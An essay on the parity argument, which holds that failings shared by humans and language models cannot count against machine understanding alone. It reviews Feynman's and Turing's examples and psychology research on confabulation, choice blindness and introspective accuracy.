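# Behaviour That Looks Like Understanding: What Human Rationalisation and Pattern-Matching Imply for Judging Machines

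## The question, and the argument from human shortcomings

In debates about artificial intelligence, the parity argument holds that a failing shared by people and machines cannot count against understanding in machines alone. Critics conclude that AI systems understand nothing because the systems give false accounts of how they reached an answer, pass tests on a subject and then fail easy questions about it, and use words without any evident grasp of their meaning. Defenders reply that people do all of this too. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether this reply only removes an objection to machine understanding, helps to establish it, or casts doubt on human understanding as well.

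A case from Brazil shows how a person can sound knowledgeable without understanding. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1997) describes sitting in on an oral entrance examination for an engineering school there. One candidate answered all the examiners' questions well. He gave a perfect definition of diamagnetism, the weak repulsion that some materials show in a magnetic field. The examiners then asked what happens to light that passes at an angle through a sheet of material with a given thickness and refractive index (the number that determines how sharply a material bends light). He said that the light comes out parallel to its original path but displaced, and he calculated by how much. Afterwards, Feynman asked him to name a diamagnetic substance, and he could not. Feynman also asked him to imagine looking at something on the table through a book made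 of solid glass, and to say what would happen to the image as the book was tilted. The candidate said that the image would turn by twice the angle of the tilt.

That is the rule for a mirror, but a glass book is a sheet of material with a refractive index, so Feynman was asking about a problem the candidate had just solved. For a sheet of thickness *t* and index *n*, tilted by an angle *θ*, the light shifts sideways by *t* sin(*θ* − *φ*)/cos *φ*, where sin *φ* = sin *θ*/*n*, and its direction does not change. With a book three centimetres thick, an index of 1.5 and a tilt of 30 degrees, the shift is about six millimetres. The candidate could do this calculation but did not see that the question called for it.

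Feynman (1963) had told a similar story much earlier, at a conference in Rio de Janeiro, in *The Problem of Teaching Physics in Latin America*. Advanced students could recite Brewster's law, which gives the angle at which light reflecting off a material becomes completely polarised, so that its waves all vibrate in one direction. He asked them what they would see if they turned a polarising filter while looking through it at sunlight reflecting off the bay outside. Nobody knew. He compared the students to a book whose index has an entry for Brewster's law but none for sun reflecting on a bay. Both stories are one teacher's recollections and don't say how many students failed, so they illustrate the condition but don't show how common it is. Others have recognised it in themselves. In Physics Today's *How to teach me physics*, a physicist admits to having memorised equations and procedures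 to get through examinations.

### What it is to understand a subject

The candidate knew many facts but, at least in this area of optics, he lacked understanding, which is a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together. A person shows understanding by handling new cases, explaining, and spotting errors. Chen, Grimm and colleagues start from the same commonsense idea in *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review of the concept in philosophy and computer science. They infer that understanding comes in degrees, since a person can see more or fewer of the connections.

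Understanding requires more than knowing isolated facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can know that it is raining while knowing very little about why it is raining or what rain consists of. In an example the entry takes from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, someone who hears from a reliable source that the moon's pull causes the tides now knows why the tides rise and fall, but would naturally keep asking until they saw how the cause produces the effect. Car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Feynman's glass book was a mild test of this kind of understanding.

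Understanding is also not the same as the feeling of having understood. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel observed that a bad explanation can remove someone's puzzlement as thoroughly as a good one. Conspiracy theorists, for example, often have the feeling. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits with reviving the topic.

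Nobody can observe understanding directly, so examiners rely on performance, meaning how well a person or machine does on a particular test on a particular occasion. From performance they infer competence, the underlying capacity the test is meant to reveal. Chen and colleagues show how the two can differ, using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds the answer in a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes it from Newton's physics, *d* = ½*gt*². The formula ignores air friction, so on one assessment EQUATION gets 76% of the answers right and LOOK-UP gets 83%. An observer who equates understanding with good performance will rank LOOK-UP higher. An observer who treats performance as indirect evidence of what goes on inside will prefer EQUATION, because only EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time.

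If somebody asks about a time that is missing from the table, LOOK-UP has nothing to return, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres for a fall of 2.5 seconds. New cases therefore matter to both observers, since the first counts handling them as part of the ability itself and the second treats them as a clue to the machinery. The Brazilian candidate did calculate the displacement of the light, so he was not a pure look-up table, but his competence was much narrower than his performance had led the examiners to believe.

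### Three things "without understanding" can mean

People use the phrase "without understanding" for three conditions that are easy to run together.

One such shortcoming is not knowing how one reached an answer. Philosophers' stock example is the chicken-sexer, who can tell male chicks from female ones but cannot say how. Such a worker lacks a self-explanation, an account of how or why one reached an answer or a choice. Philosophers dispute how much this matters to understanding. Linda Zagzebski, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, ties understanding to first-person transparency and an ability to articulate reasons, while Stephen Grimm allows that understanding can be inarticulate. But explaining a subject and explaining oneself are separate tasks. A mechanic may correctly describe how a worn part stops an engine and still be wrong about which noise led him to the fault.

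Another is not grasping the subject, which was the candidate's trouble with the glass book.

The remaining condition is that a person grasps the subject but doesn't use that grasp at the time. Alan Turing (1950), the British mathematician who proposed judging machines by conversation, gives himself as an example. He writes that machines constantly surprised him, largely because he worked out what they would do "in a hurried, slipshod fashion", assuming for example that the voltage at one point should be the same as at another. He knew better but had not stopped to apply what he knew. This can explain occasional lapses, but if a person lapses constantly, it becomes doubtful that they grasp the subject at all. Chen and colleagues imagine someone whose brain demonstrably encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it, and they suggest that we might be reluctant to say that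 this person understands the law.

Evidence for one of these conditions is often no evidence for another. The Brazilian candidate might have said truthfully that he had memorised his definition of diamagnetism. He would then have known exactly how he reached his answer and still not have understood the subject. The mechanic understands the subject but cannot say how he reached his answer. An experiment in which people misreport their reasons for a choice therefore does not show how well they understand the options, and the same caution applies to machines.

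### Language models and chains of thought

The machines at issue are mostly language models, AI systems that developers train to predict text and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Lin (2026) explains how they work in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. A model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. During training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They then adjust the same weights by training the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses and on the preferences of human raters. To generate an answer, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.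 Lin stresses that the result is not a table of canned replies, though models do sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word.

A finished product usually contains more than the model. GeneGPT, a system that connected a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Anyone who claims that "the AI" does or does not understand genomics has to specify whether they mean the model or the whole system.

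A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Given a question about a falling stone, a model may first write out the formula, then the square of the time, then the product. Each new token depends on the text so far, so these steps can change the answer. They also read like an explanation of how the model reached its answer, but the way they are produced does not guarantee that the explanation is accurate.

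### Parrots and oral examinations

Long before computers, philosophers asked what fluent speech proves. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Descartes held the fitting use of words to be the only reliable outward sign of thought. He argued that a machine might respond to a particular stimulus with a particular phrase, but could never arrange words appropriately across the endless variety of situations people handle.

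Later in the same century, John Locke gave speech less weight in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*. Parrots can learn to make articulate sounds, he wrote, but they are incapable of language because a speaker must also use the sounds as signs of ideas in his own mind. People learn words from the cradle, often before they have the ideas that the words stand for, and seldom take care to settle what they mean. So "not only children but men" speak several words "no otherwise than parrots do". Locke called a word with no idea behind it "insignificant noise", but he distinguished this from a word used with an incomplete idea. A child who has noticed only the shining yellow of gold will call the same colour in a peacock's tail gold too. The child means something by the word, though less than a person who has added weight, fusibility and malleability to the idea.

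The comparison to a parrot is now used to insult machines. A 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", and *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes its description of a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". According to Lin, that claim was only one part of a broader critique of scale, data and social harm, and the slogan has since spread beyond that critique. Locke was criticising human speech, and recent writers, including Robin Hanson and Sarah Constantin, have also criticised human talk that has little thought behind it.

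Turing treated telling understanding from parroting as a practical problem. He was answering a lecture by Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, who had refused to equate machine with brain until a machine could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing pointed out that examiners already use the *viva voce*, or oral examination, to find out whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined one about Shakespeare's line comparing the beloved to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness replies that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan. The witness agrees that it would, but says nobody wants that comparison. The examiner then says that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick, the genial Dickens character, would probably not mind the comparison.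 The witness answers that a winter's day means a typical one, and Christmas is special.

Each question changes one thing, first the metre, then the word's associations, then an exception to those associations, to test whether the answer changes as it should. Feynman did the same when he replaced the sheet of material with a book. Turing conceded that Jefferson would be right to dismiss a switch-operated recording of someone reading a sonnet as an "easy contrivance". He did not think Jefferson would say the same of a machine whose answers stayed this good under questioning.

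Turing also applied Jefferson's demand to people. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, people follow what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no good reason to hold machines to a stricter standard. The philosopher John Searle later rejected this line of reply.

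Turing's second remark is even closer to the modern argument. Results in mathematical logic show that any machine of a certain type will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, and some people took this as proof of human superiority. Turing replied that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits. He added that we give wrong answers too often ourselves to be "very pleased at such evidence of fallibility" in machines.

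### The parity argument

Writers on language models have since extended that remark from wrong answers to nearly every fault critics find in the systems. Their reasoning has the following steps.

1. People often show the outward signs of understanding when understanding is absent.
2. We credit people with understanding all the same.
3. The failings that critics cite against machines are failings that people share.
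4. Like evidence deserves like verdicts, unless there is a relevant difference between the cases.
5. So these failings do not show that machines lack understanding.

Feynman's students and Locke's parrot-like speakers illustrate step 1, and Turing's polite convention describes step 2. Few people test their colleagues before accepting that those colleagues understand their own work.

Michael Rowe states step 3 plainly and informally in *Human cognition has the same limitations we criticise in LLMs*. Critics call language models mere pattern-matchers, but Rowe holds that people also mostly pattern-match, or answer by resemblance to earlier cases. (The resemblance may be superficial, as when the candidate treated glass as a mirror, or structural, as when a mechanic recognises a familiar fault in an unfamiliar engine.) He also holds that most human reasoning is rationalisation, which means giving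 reasons after the fact for a belief or an act that those reasons did not produce. He likens models' false statements, which engineers call hallucinations, to human confabulation, in which a person sincerely gives a false account without being aware of having made it up. His example is witnesses who confidently recall events that never happened. Rowe asserts these likenesses but does not measure them, so step 3 depends on the experiments on people and on machines.

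Step 4 is the principle that gives the argument its force, and Daniel Miessler (2025) makes it the title of his piece, *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*. One complaint he addresses is that a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. He replies that results would also vary enormously if you asked a hundred security experts how to carry out a security assessment, or had one expert assess the same target ten times over a few months. If nobody concludes from this that the experts are incompetent, variation alone is not enough to conclude that the model is.

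A failing is evidence against understanding only to the extent that those who understand show it less often than those who do not. If competent people confabulate as often as incompetent people, confabulation is little evidence about anyone's competence, and a critic who wants to count it against machines has to show how their case differs. The clause about a relevant difference allows for this. The difference might be in how often the failing occurs, what triggers it, or what else the person or machine can do.

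The human and machine failings also have to be of the same kind. A person who misreports why she chose one jacket over another does not know how she made the choice, but that does not excuse a machine's failure to apply a law of physics to a new case.

Step 5 removes one sort of evidence against machine understanding but supplies none in favour. It also leaves unanswered any objection that does not rest on failings. Chen and colleagues describe two such objections, each based on an extra requirement that some thinkers add. One is that a system have the right causal history, for instance real contact with the things its words refer to. The other is that it have subjective experience. Someone who denies understanding to machines on either ground would deny it even to a machine that never made a mistake.

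### Stronger conclusions

The argument depends on keeping the ordinary view that people understand things, despite their rationalising and pattern-matching, and on judging machines just as leniently. Some writers go further, but their positions conflict with one another.

Some conclude that machines do have the capacities in question. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes in their *Nature* paper *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They write, in a passage that Daily Nous reproduces in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that present systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" once we compare them fairly and avoid judging them by human peculiarities. Erika Johnson, in a summary for the University of California, explains that they weigh increasingly demanding evidence, as one would for a human being. This evidence ranges from basic literacy and adequate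 conversation, through olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, to revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They judge that frontier models already meet all but the last of these standards. Their conclusion concerns general intelligence, which is not quite the same as understanding a subject, and it rests on what machines get right as well as on excusing what they get wrong.

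Others keep the harsh verdict on machines and extend it to people. Rowe raises this possibility: "Maybe we don't 'really understand' either." He notes that many people struggle to define understanding without appealing to a feeling or to consciousness, and adds that what we call understanding might be one more pattern we have learned to recognise. This view drops the assumption that the credit in step 2 is deserved.

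Another possible response is to fault the evidence used to judge understanding. Freire and colleagues argue that language models have broken the practical link between fluent talk and a mind. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds, for the impression of a mind that fluent text creates. Their argument is about machines, but the examples of Locke's speakers and Feynman's students suggest that it applies to people too, in which case talk and examination results would be poor evidence of understanding in anyone. Anyone who accepts this cannot cite a model's olympiad medal as proof that it understands mathematics, or its blunders as proof that it does not.

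## Mistaken explanations of one's own choices

Step 3 of the parity argument is that people share the failings critics find in machines. One of those failings is giving a false account of one's own thinking. Psychologists have studied it for nearly a century, with conflicting results. In some experiments people readily give reasons for choices they never made, while in others they give more accurate accounts of how they chose than specialists expected.

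### Confabulation, rationalisation, lying and error

Suppose a manager turns down a job applicant because the man reminds him of an old rival, then tells a colleague that the applicant had too little experience. If the manager knows about the resemblance and hides it, he is lying. If he believes he based the decision on experience, he is confabulating, because he has made up a false account without realising it. He is also rationalising, because the reason he gives did not produce his decision. If he had instead turned the applicant down because he misread "twelve years" on the application as "two years", his explanation would be true, though he would have made a simple error about the applicant.

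People can rationalise without confabulating. A politician who votes on party orders and afterwards looks for arguments in favour may know that the decision came before the arguments. People can also confabulate about things other than reasons, like the witnesses in Rowe's example. Clinicians use "rationalisation" more narrowly. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) quotes a psychiatric manual that reserves the term for reassuring or self-serving explanations that conceal a person's true motives. The broader sense suits most of the experiments better, since few people have much pride at stake in choices such as which stockings to pick.

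To tell whether someone is confabulating, an investigator needs to know what really caused their choice. In everyday life nobody knows this for certain, so experimenters arrange the cause themselves and then ask people to explain what they did.

### The stockings study

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a consumer survey in which interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

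Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly cause a choice of that sort. Knit, sheerness and weave are familiar reasons for liking a pair of stockings, unlike its position on a table. If so, onlookers who share the same assumptions should give the same explanations without having chosen anything.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested that prediction. They asked women to read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job and rate how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Different readers saw different combinations, so the experimenters could calculate how much each detail affected the ratings. They then correlated these effects with the effects the readers reported,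 where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 no relation and −1 perfect opposition. The correlation was 0.94 for intelligence, but −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect them, and their answers correlated between 0.77 and 0.99 with the readers' reports. They were as accurate as the readers about intelligence and as inaccurate about the rest. So even the readers' accurate reports need not have come from introspection.

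Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. They also conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

A more damaging objection is that the shoppers may have been telling the truth. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that the shoppers examined the stockings one pair at a time from left to right. Suppose a shopper follows the rule "prefer the pair in my hand unless it is worse than the last one". If all four pairs are identical, she will always choose the right-most. She has compared quality at every step, so she is right to say that she chose on quality. Position affected only the order in which she examined the pairs. Newell and Shanks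 compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-examination of the case, makes the related complaint that researchers have treated the causes of a decision process as if they were the process, and have then faulted people for not perceiving them.

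Nobody has shown that the shoppers used this rule, but the interviewers never asked about it, so the study cannot rule it out. If the shoppers did use it, they were still wrong to think the last pair was better than the others. But that mistake was about the stockings, just as the manager's was about the application, and their explanation of the choice could still be true.

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies avoids this problem but has a different one. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, including "ocean–moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers, such as the detergent Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never cited them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some of them must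 have been leaving out a real influence. But if 10% would have given the intended answer anyway, about half of those who gave it did not need the cue. Their stated reasons may have been correct, but the data cannot show which students they were.

### Swapped photographs

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving mistaken explanations of their own choices. An experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. He then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a conjuror's trick with a hidden card to hand over the rejected face instead.

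In 354 swapped trials, participants noticed the swap at once only 46 times, or 13%. Including trials where participants later said they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. This is an overestimate, because people who catch one swap start watching for others. When Johansson and colleagues dropped every trial after a participant's first detection, the total fell to about 20%. Participants noticed somewhat more swaps when they had more time to choose, but no more when the two faces were very different than when they were similar. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes the same trick with jam and tea, where participants tasted or smelled the product again while explaining their choice. They detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when bitter grapefruit replaced cinnamon-apple jam.

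Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the wrong face but said nothing out of politeness. In 2026, researchers compared people with language models on a version of the task.

The reasons participants gave are more relevant to self-explanation than their failure to notice the swaps. Three raters who did not know which trials involved a swap scored each explanation for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. Some explanations were confabulated, because they cited a feature that only the substituted face had. For example, a participant who had picked a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair. Others came from the original choice, as when a participant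 holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many were too vague to assign to either face. People missed roughly three-quarters or more of the swaps, but only some of their explanations for those choices can be shown to be false.

The result's implications for ordinary choices are less clear. Participants explained swapped and unswapped choices in similar terms, and Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading" of this, on which confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting needs special argument. But the similarity is also compatible with people often being right about their unswapped choices. A person who has accepted the wrong photograph is answering a question with a false premise. If she trusts the experimenter and looks for reasons in the picture in front of her, she will go wrong on swapped trials and may often be right on the others,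 where the picture does show what attracted her.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported in 2014 that the swaps affected later choices. When participants chose again between the same pairs, they were more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected if the experimenter had passed it off as their choice. They also rated it as more attractive. This complicates the idea of a false explanation, because someone who invents a liking for dark hair may come to have it, and that reason may be true the next time she gives it.

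### Guided recall

Petitmengin and her co-authors suspected that people do have access to their choices, but that the usual question does not prompt them to use it. They repeated the photograph experiment with 30 management and engineering students. In two of each student's three swapped trials, they handed over the photograph and asked why the student had chosen it, as Johansson had. In the other, they laid the photograph face down, and an interviewer spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student recall the moment of choice. The interviewer asked open questions, such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?", and never asked "why", which tends to elicit justifications. The student turned the photograph over only after the interview.

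After guided recall, students detected 20 of 25 swaps, or 80%. Without it they detected 16 of 48, or 33%. (Elsewhere the paper gives totals of 24 and 46 trials, which would change the percentages very little.) The guided students did better even though they had to remember the face for far longer. But they noticed only 8 of the 25 swaps when they turned the photograph over, compared with 5 of 48 without guidance. Students reported the other detections when questioned at the end of the experiment, in some cases only after the experimenters had revealed the trick.

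Petitmengin and colleagues knew which photographs they had swapped when they conducted the interviews. They argue that this could not have biased the result, because the interviewer never described the faces and anyone can check the recordings. But the study was small and the interviewer hoped participants would detect the swaps, so someone else still needs to repeat it.

Even if the figures hold up, people can remember a face without knowing what drew them to it. Some students said they had mentally laid one face over the other like tracing paper, and others said they had imagined how the woman would react if they said hello. Petitmengin and colleagues take the students' good memory for faces as evidence that these descriptions are reliable too. But they had no independent record of how the students chose, although they suggest that tracking eye movements could provide one. Their experiment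 does show that many people in the original version could probably have remembered their choice but did not try. They conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but can learn to become aware.

### Split brains and moral dumbfounding

Some of the best-known evidence comes from people whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. Each half receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left half controls speech. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of one such patient's brain and a snow scene to the right half. They asked him to pick matching pictures from a set, and he picked a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said the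 claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The speaking half of the patient's brain had not seen the snow. It had seen a claw and a hand pointing at a shovel, and the patient connected the two sensibly without any sign that he was guessing. This is an unusually clear case of confabulation, because the experimenters knew both the real cause and that the speaker had no access to it. But it is a poor guide to other people, because the surgery had cut off information that someone with an intact brain may have and use. Few people have had the operation, and researchers still argue about how divided it leaves them. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate, in speech or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in their visual field, but who could not compare objects on opposite sides.

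Jonathan Haidt studied moral judgements in people with no brain injury. In 2000 he and two colleagues interviewed 30 American students about several situations, including a story in which a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students condemned the pair and gave reasons, such as the danger of birth defects, and the interviewer answered each by pointing to details of the story. Many students then gave up their reasons but still condemned the pair, saying they knew it was wrong but could not explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as a sign that moral judgements come from quick intuitions, and that people usually find the reasons afterwards.

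A student who admits that she cannot explain her verdict is not confabulating and, if anything, has noticed the limits of her self-knowledge. The evidence for rationalisation comes from earlier in the interview, when students gave reasons that their verdicts did not seem to depend on. Edward Royzman and colleagues challenged that interpretation in 2015, when they found that participants tended not to believe the story's assurance that nobody came to harm. If a student thinks that the siblings probably did damage their relationship, harm may have been her real reason all along, and she dropped it because the interviewer ruled it out. An act can also be wrong because of the risk, even when it turns out well, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. Cillian McHugh and colleagues did find dumbfounded people again in 2017, but the number depended on how they defined dumbfounding. Haidt's interviews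 are good evidence that people can hold a moral view more firmly than any reason they can state for it, but weaker evidence that the stated reasons played no part.

### Checking explanations against a hundred choices

None of these experiments measures how well people explain decisions that nobody has tampered with. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They report five studies with 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers.

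Each chooser made 100 choices, either between imaginary homes to rent or between real films. A table described both options on nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards the chooser reported how much each feature had counted. To check these reports, the researchers had to work out from the choices alone how much each feature really had counted. In the standard model of such decisions, a home's value is the sum of its scores on the nine features, each multiplied by a weight:

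*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

The person chooses the home with the higher total. Suppose home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, home B scores 0.5 and 0.9, and the two are equal in everything else. Someone with a weight of 0.75 on size and 0.20 on kitchens gives A about 0.72 and B about 0.56, and chooses A. Someone with those weights reversed gives A 0.33 and B about 0.78, and chooses B. Many different weights could explain one choice, but only certain weights fit 100 choices, and a computer can search for the set that fits best.

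Many people do not weigh everything up this way. Some decide on a single feature, some count all the features they care about equally, and some just note which option is better on each feature, without asking by how much. Morris and colleagues also fitted these shortcuts to people's choices, and found that only 40% of people used the full calculation. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so they may have marked people wrong for accurately describing a shortcut. Morris and colleagues tested their own procedure on simulated choosers whose weights they knew, and it recovered the right answers.

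The average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights that fitted their choices was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on one feature, and they could score a perfect 1 by naming it. Excluding everyone who relied on one feature lowers the averages slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People did less well at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly said which combination of short cuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing, so more than half got at least part of the method wrong.

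A high correlation does not by itself show that people have any special access to their own minds. Nisbett and Bellows's readers were almost perfectly accurate about intelligence, but so were women who had never seen the file. Morris and colleagues provided a comparison by pairing each chooser with an observer, who saw all of that person's choices and was asked for the weights and method behind them. They paid the observers for accuracy and did not pay the choosers. If people work out their reasons by watching what they do and applying general ideas about what matters in a home, the observers should have done as well as the choosers, but they did worse. Choosers' correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and by 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The observers' scores are still well above zero, so some of the choosers' accuracy may also come from inference, but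 the choosers had information that the observers lacked.

The difference might have come from private knowledge of another kind, such as "I'm someone who would hate a small home". The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, partly because observers who resembled their choosers in age, background and so on did no better than other observers. They accept that only further experiments could settle the question. They also acknowledge that the task may have made self-knowledge easy. It listed every feature in a table, which a person deciding whether to trust a stranger doesn't have, and the instructions asked people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing.

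Specialists had expected a much lower correlation. When 147 decision scientists forecast the average correlation for homes, their mean answer was 0.44, and only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80. Senior academics gave the lowest forecasts, averaging 0.32.

The stockings and the word pairs involved influences that people would not normally count as reasons. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) studied such influences in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, giving 727 people a series of tasks, each designed to produce one of 11 well-known biases. One was the anchoring effect, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. People then said whether and how each bias had affected them. Their answers correlated between 0.3 and 0.45 with the real effects, which means the answers account for between 9% and 20% of the variation in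 how biased people were. That is much less than for homes but more than Nisbett and Wilson's account would suggest, and many individuals were almost perfectly accurate.

### Does the mind make up its reasons on the spot?

Chater draws a much more sweeping conclusion from the photograph experiments. In *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, he argues that we have no stable inner beliefs and desires to observe, and that the mind improvises reasons as fast as anyone asks for them. If people found their reasons by looking inward, he writes, they would react differently when handed the wrong photograph, because those reasons would not match the face in it. Instead, they explain a choice they never made as confidently as one they did, and sometimes praise earrings that the woman they picked was not wearing.

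Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people can perceive the causes of their judgements, but accepted that people know what they feel, want and are attending to. Chater goes further and denies that there is anything settled for people to know.

The photographs do not establish this. Someone with a real preference could accept the wrong card through trust or inattention, as Petitmengin's results suggest. The participant who praised a woman's smile when the photograph showed her looking solemn was drawing on something left over from the original choice. Morris's experiments are even harder to reconcile with Chater's view. A single set of weights described each person's choices reasonably well over 100 trials, which suggests fairly stable preferences, at least for an hour or so. And if people invent their explanations from the same evidence an onlooker has, a paid onlooker with the complete record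 should have matched them.

Chater could reply that people improvise their explanations with the help of memory. Someone who has just compared a hundred homes will remember some of the comparisons and build a story that fits. But if that story draws on memories of how the person really chose, and is accurate, it isn't a fabrication in the sense that makes Chater's claim startling.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a more moderate position in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), published by the National Humanities Center. He argues that we interpret ourselves much as we interpret other people, but with some extra evidence, including our own inner speech and mental images. This fits both sets of results better, since it would explain why choosers beat observers and why they still go wrong when the evidence misleads them.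 It also explains why confabulation is so hard to notice. According to Peters's (2017) summary of the argument, people in these experiments had no idea that they were interpreting themselves, so feeling that one knows one's own mind directly is weak evidence that one does.

Inattention may account for many of the failures. In an experiment on vision, people busy with another task fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that people miss many of their own mental steps in the same way, and would notice them if they attended to them. He calls the existing evidence circumstantial. Unlike Chater's idea, his predicts that training people to attend to their thinking should make their explanations more accurate. Guided recall improved people's memory of which face they had chosen, but nobody has yet shown that it corrects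 the reasons they give.

### How common false self-explanation is

There is no single rate of mistaken explanations, because nobody has checked a representative sample of everyday explanations against the real causes. The experiments give very different figures depending on what they measure. People missed about three-quarters of the swapped photographs. More than half of Morris's participants misdescribed some part of how they chose, but most were good at reporting how much different features mattered to their choice.

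Studies of professionals suggest that they have partial insight into their own decisions. Newell and Shanks report that when 13 stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to various facts about a company, their answers correlated only 0.34 with the weights inferred from their decisions. Doctors did better when they only had to recognise their own approach. Ten months after making prescribing decisions for 130 imaginary patients, each doctor looked at 12 charts showing how different doctors had weighed the evidence, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own practice. They picked their own chart about half the time, against a quarter by chance. Newell and Shanks suspect that people often seem unaware of how they decided because researchers ask them only once, long after the event, to put numbers on what they did.

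False explanations seem most common when the real cause is something people do not regard as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Latané and Darley asked participants about this subtly, directly, tactfully and bluntly, but the participants persistently denied that the other people had influenced them. Explanations are more accurate when people weigh explicit features they care about. Confabulation is an ordinary human failing that experimenters can produce quite easily, but the evidence does not support the claim that most human explanations are confabulated.

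### Being wrong about oneself and right about the subject

An experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931 shows that people can understand a problem and still be completely wrong about how they solved it. Nisbett and Wilson describe it in detail. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to make one cord into a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to one cord, set it swinging, ran to fetch the other and caught the weight as it came back.

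When Maier asked how the idea had come to them, people said it had just dawned on them, or it was the only thing left. A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier had also given some people a useless hint before the useful one, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had helped.

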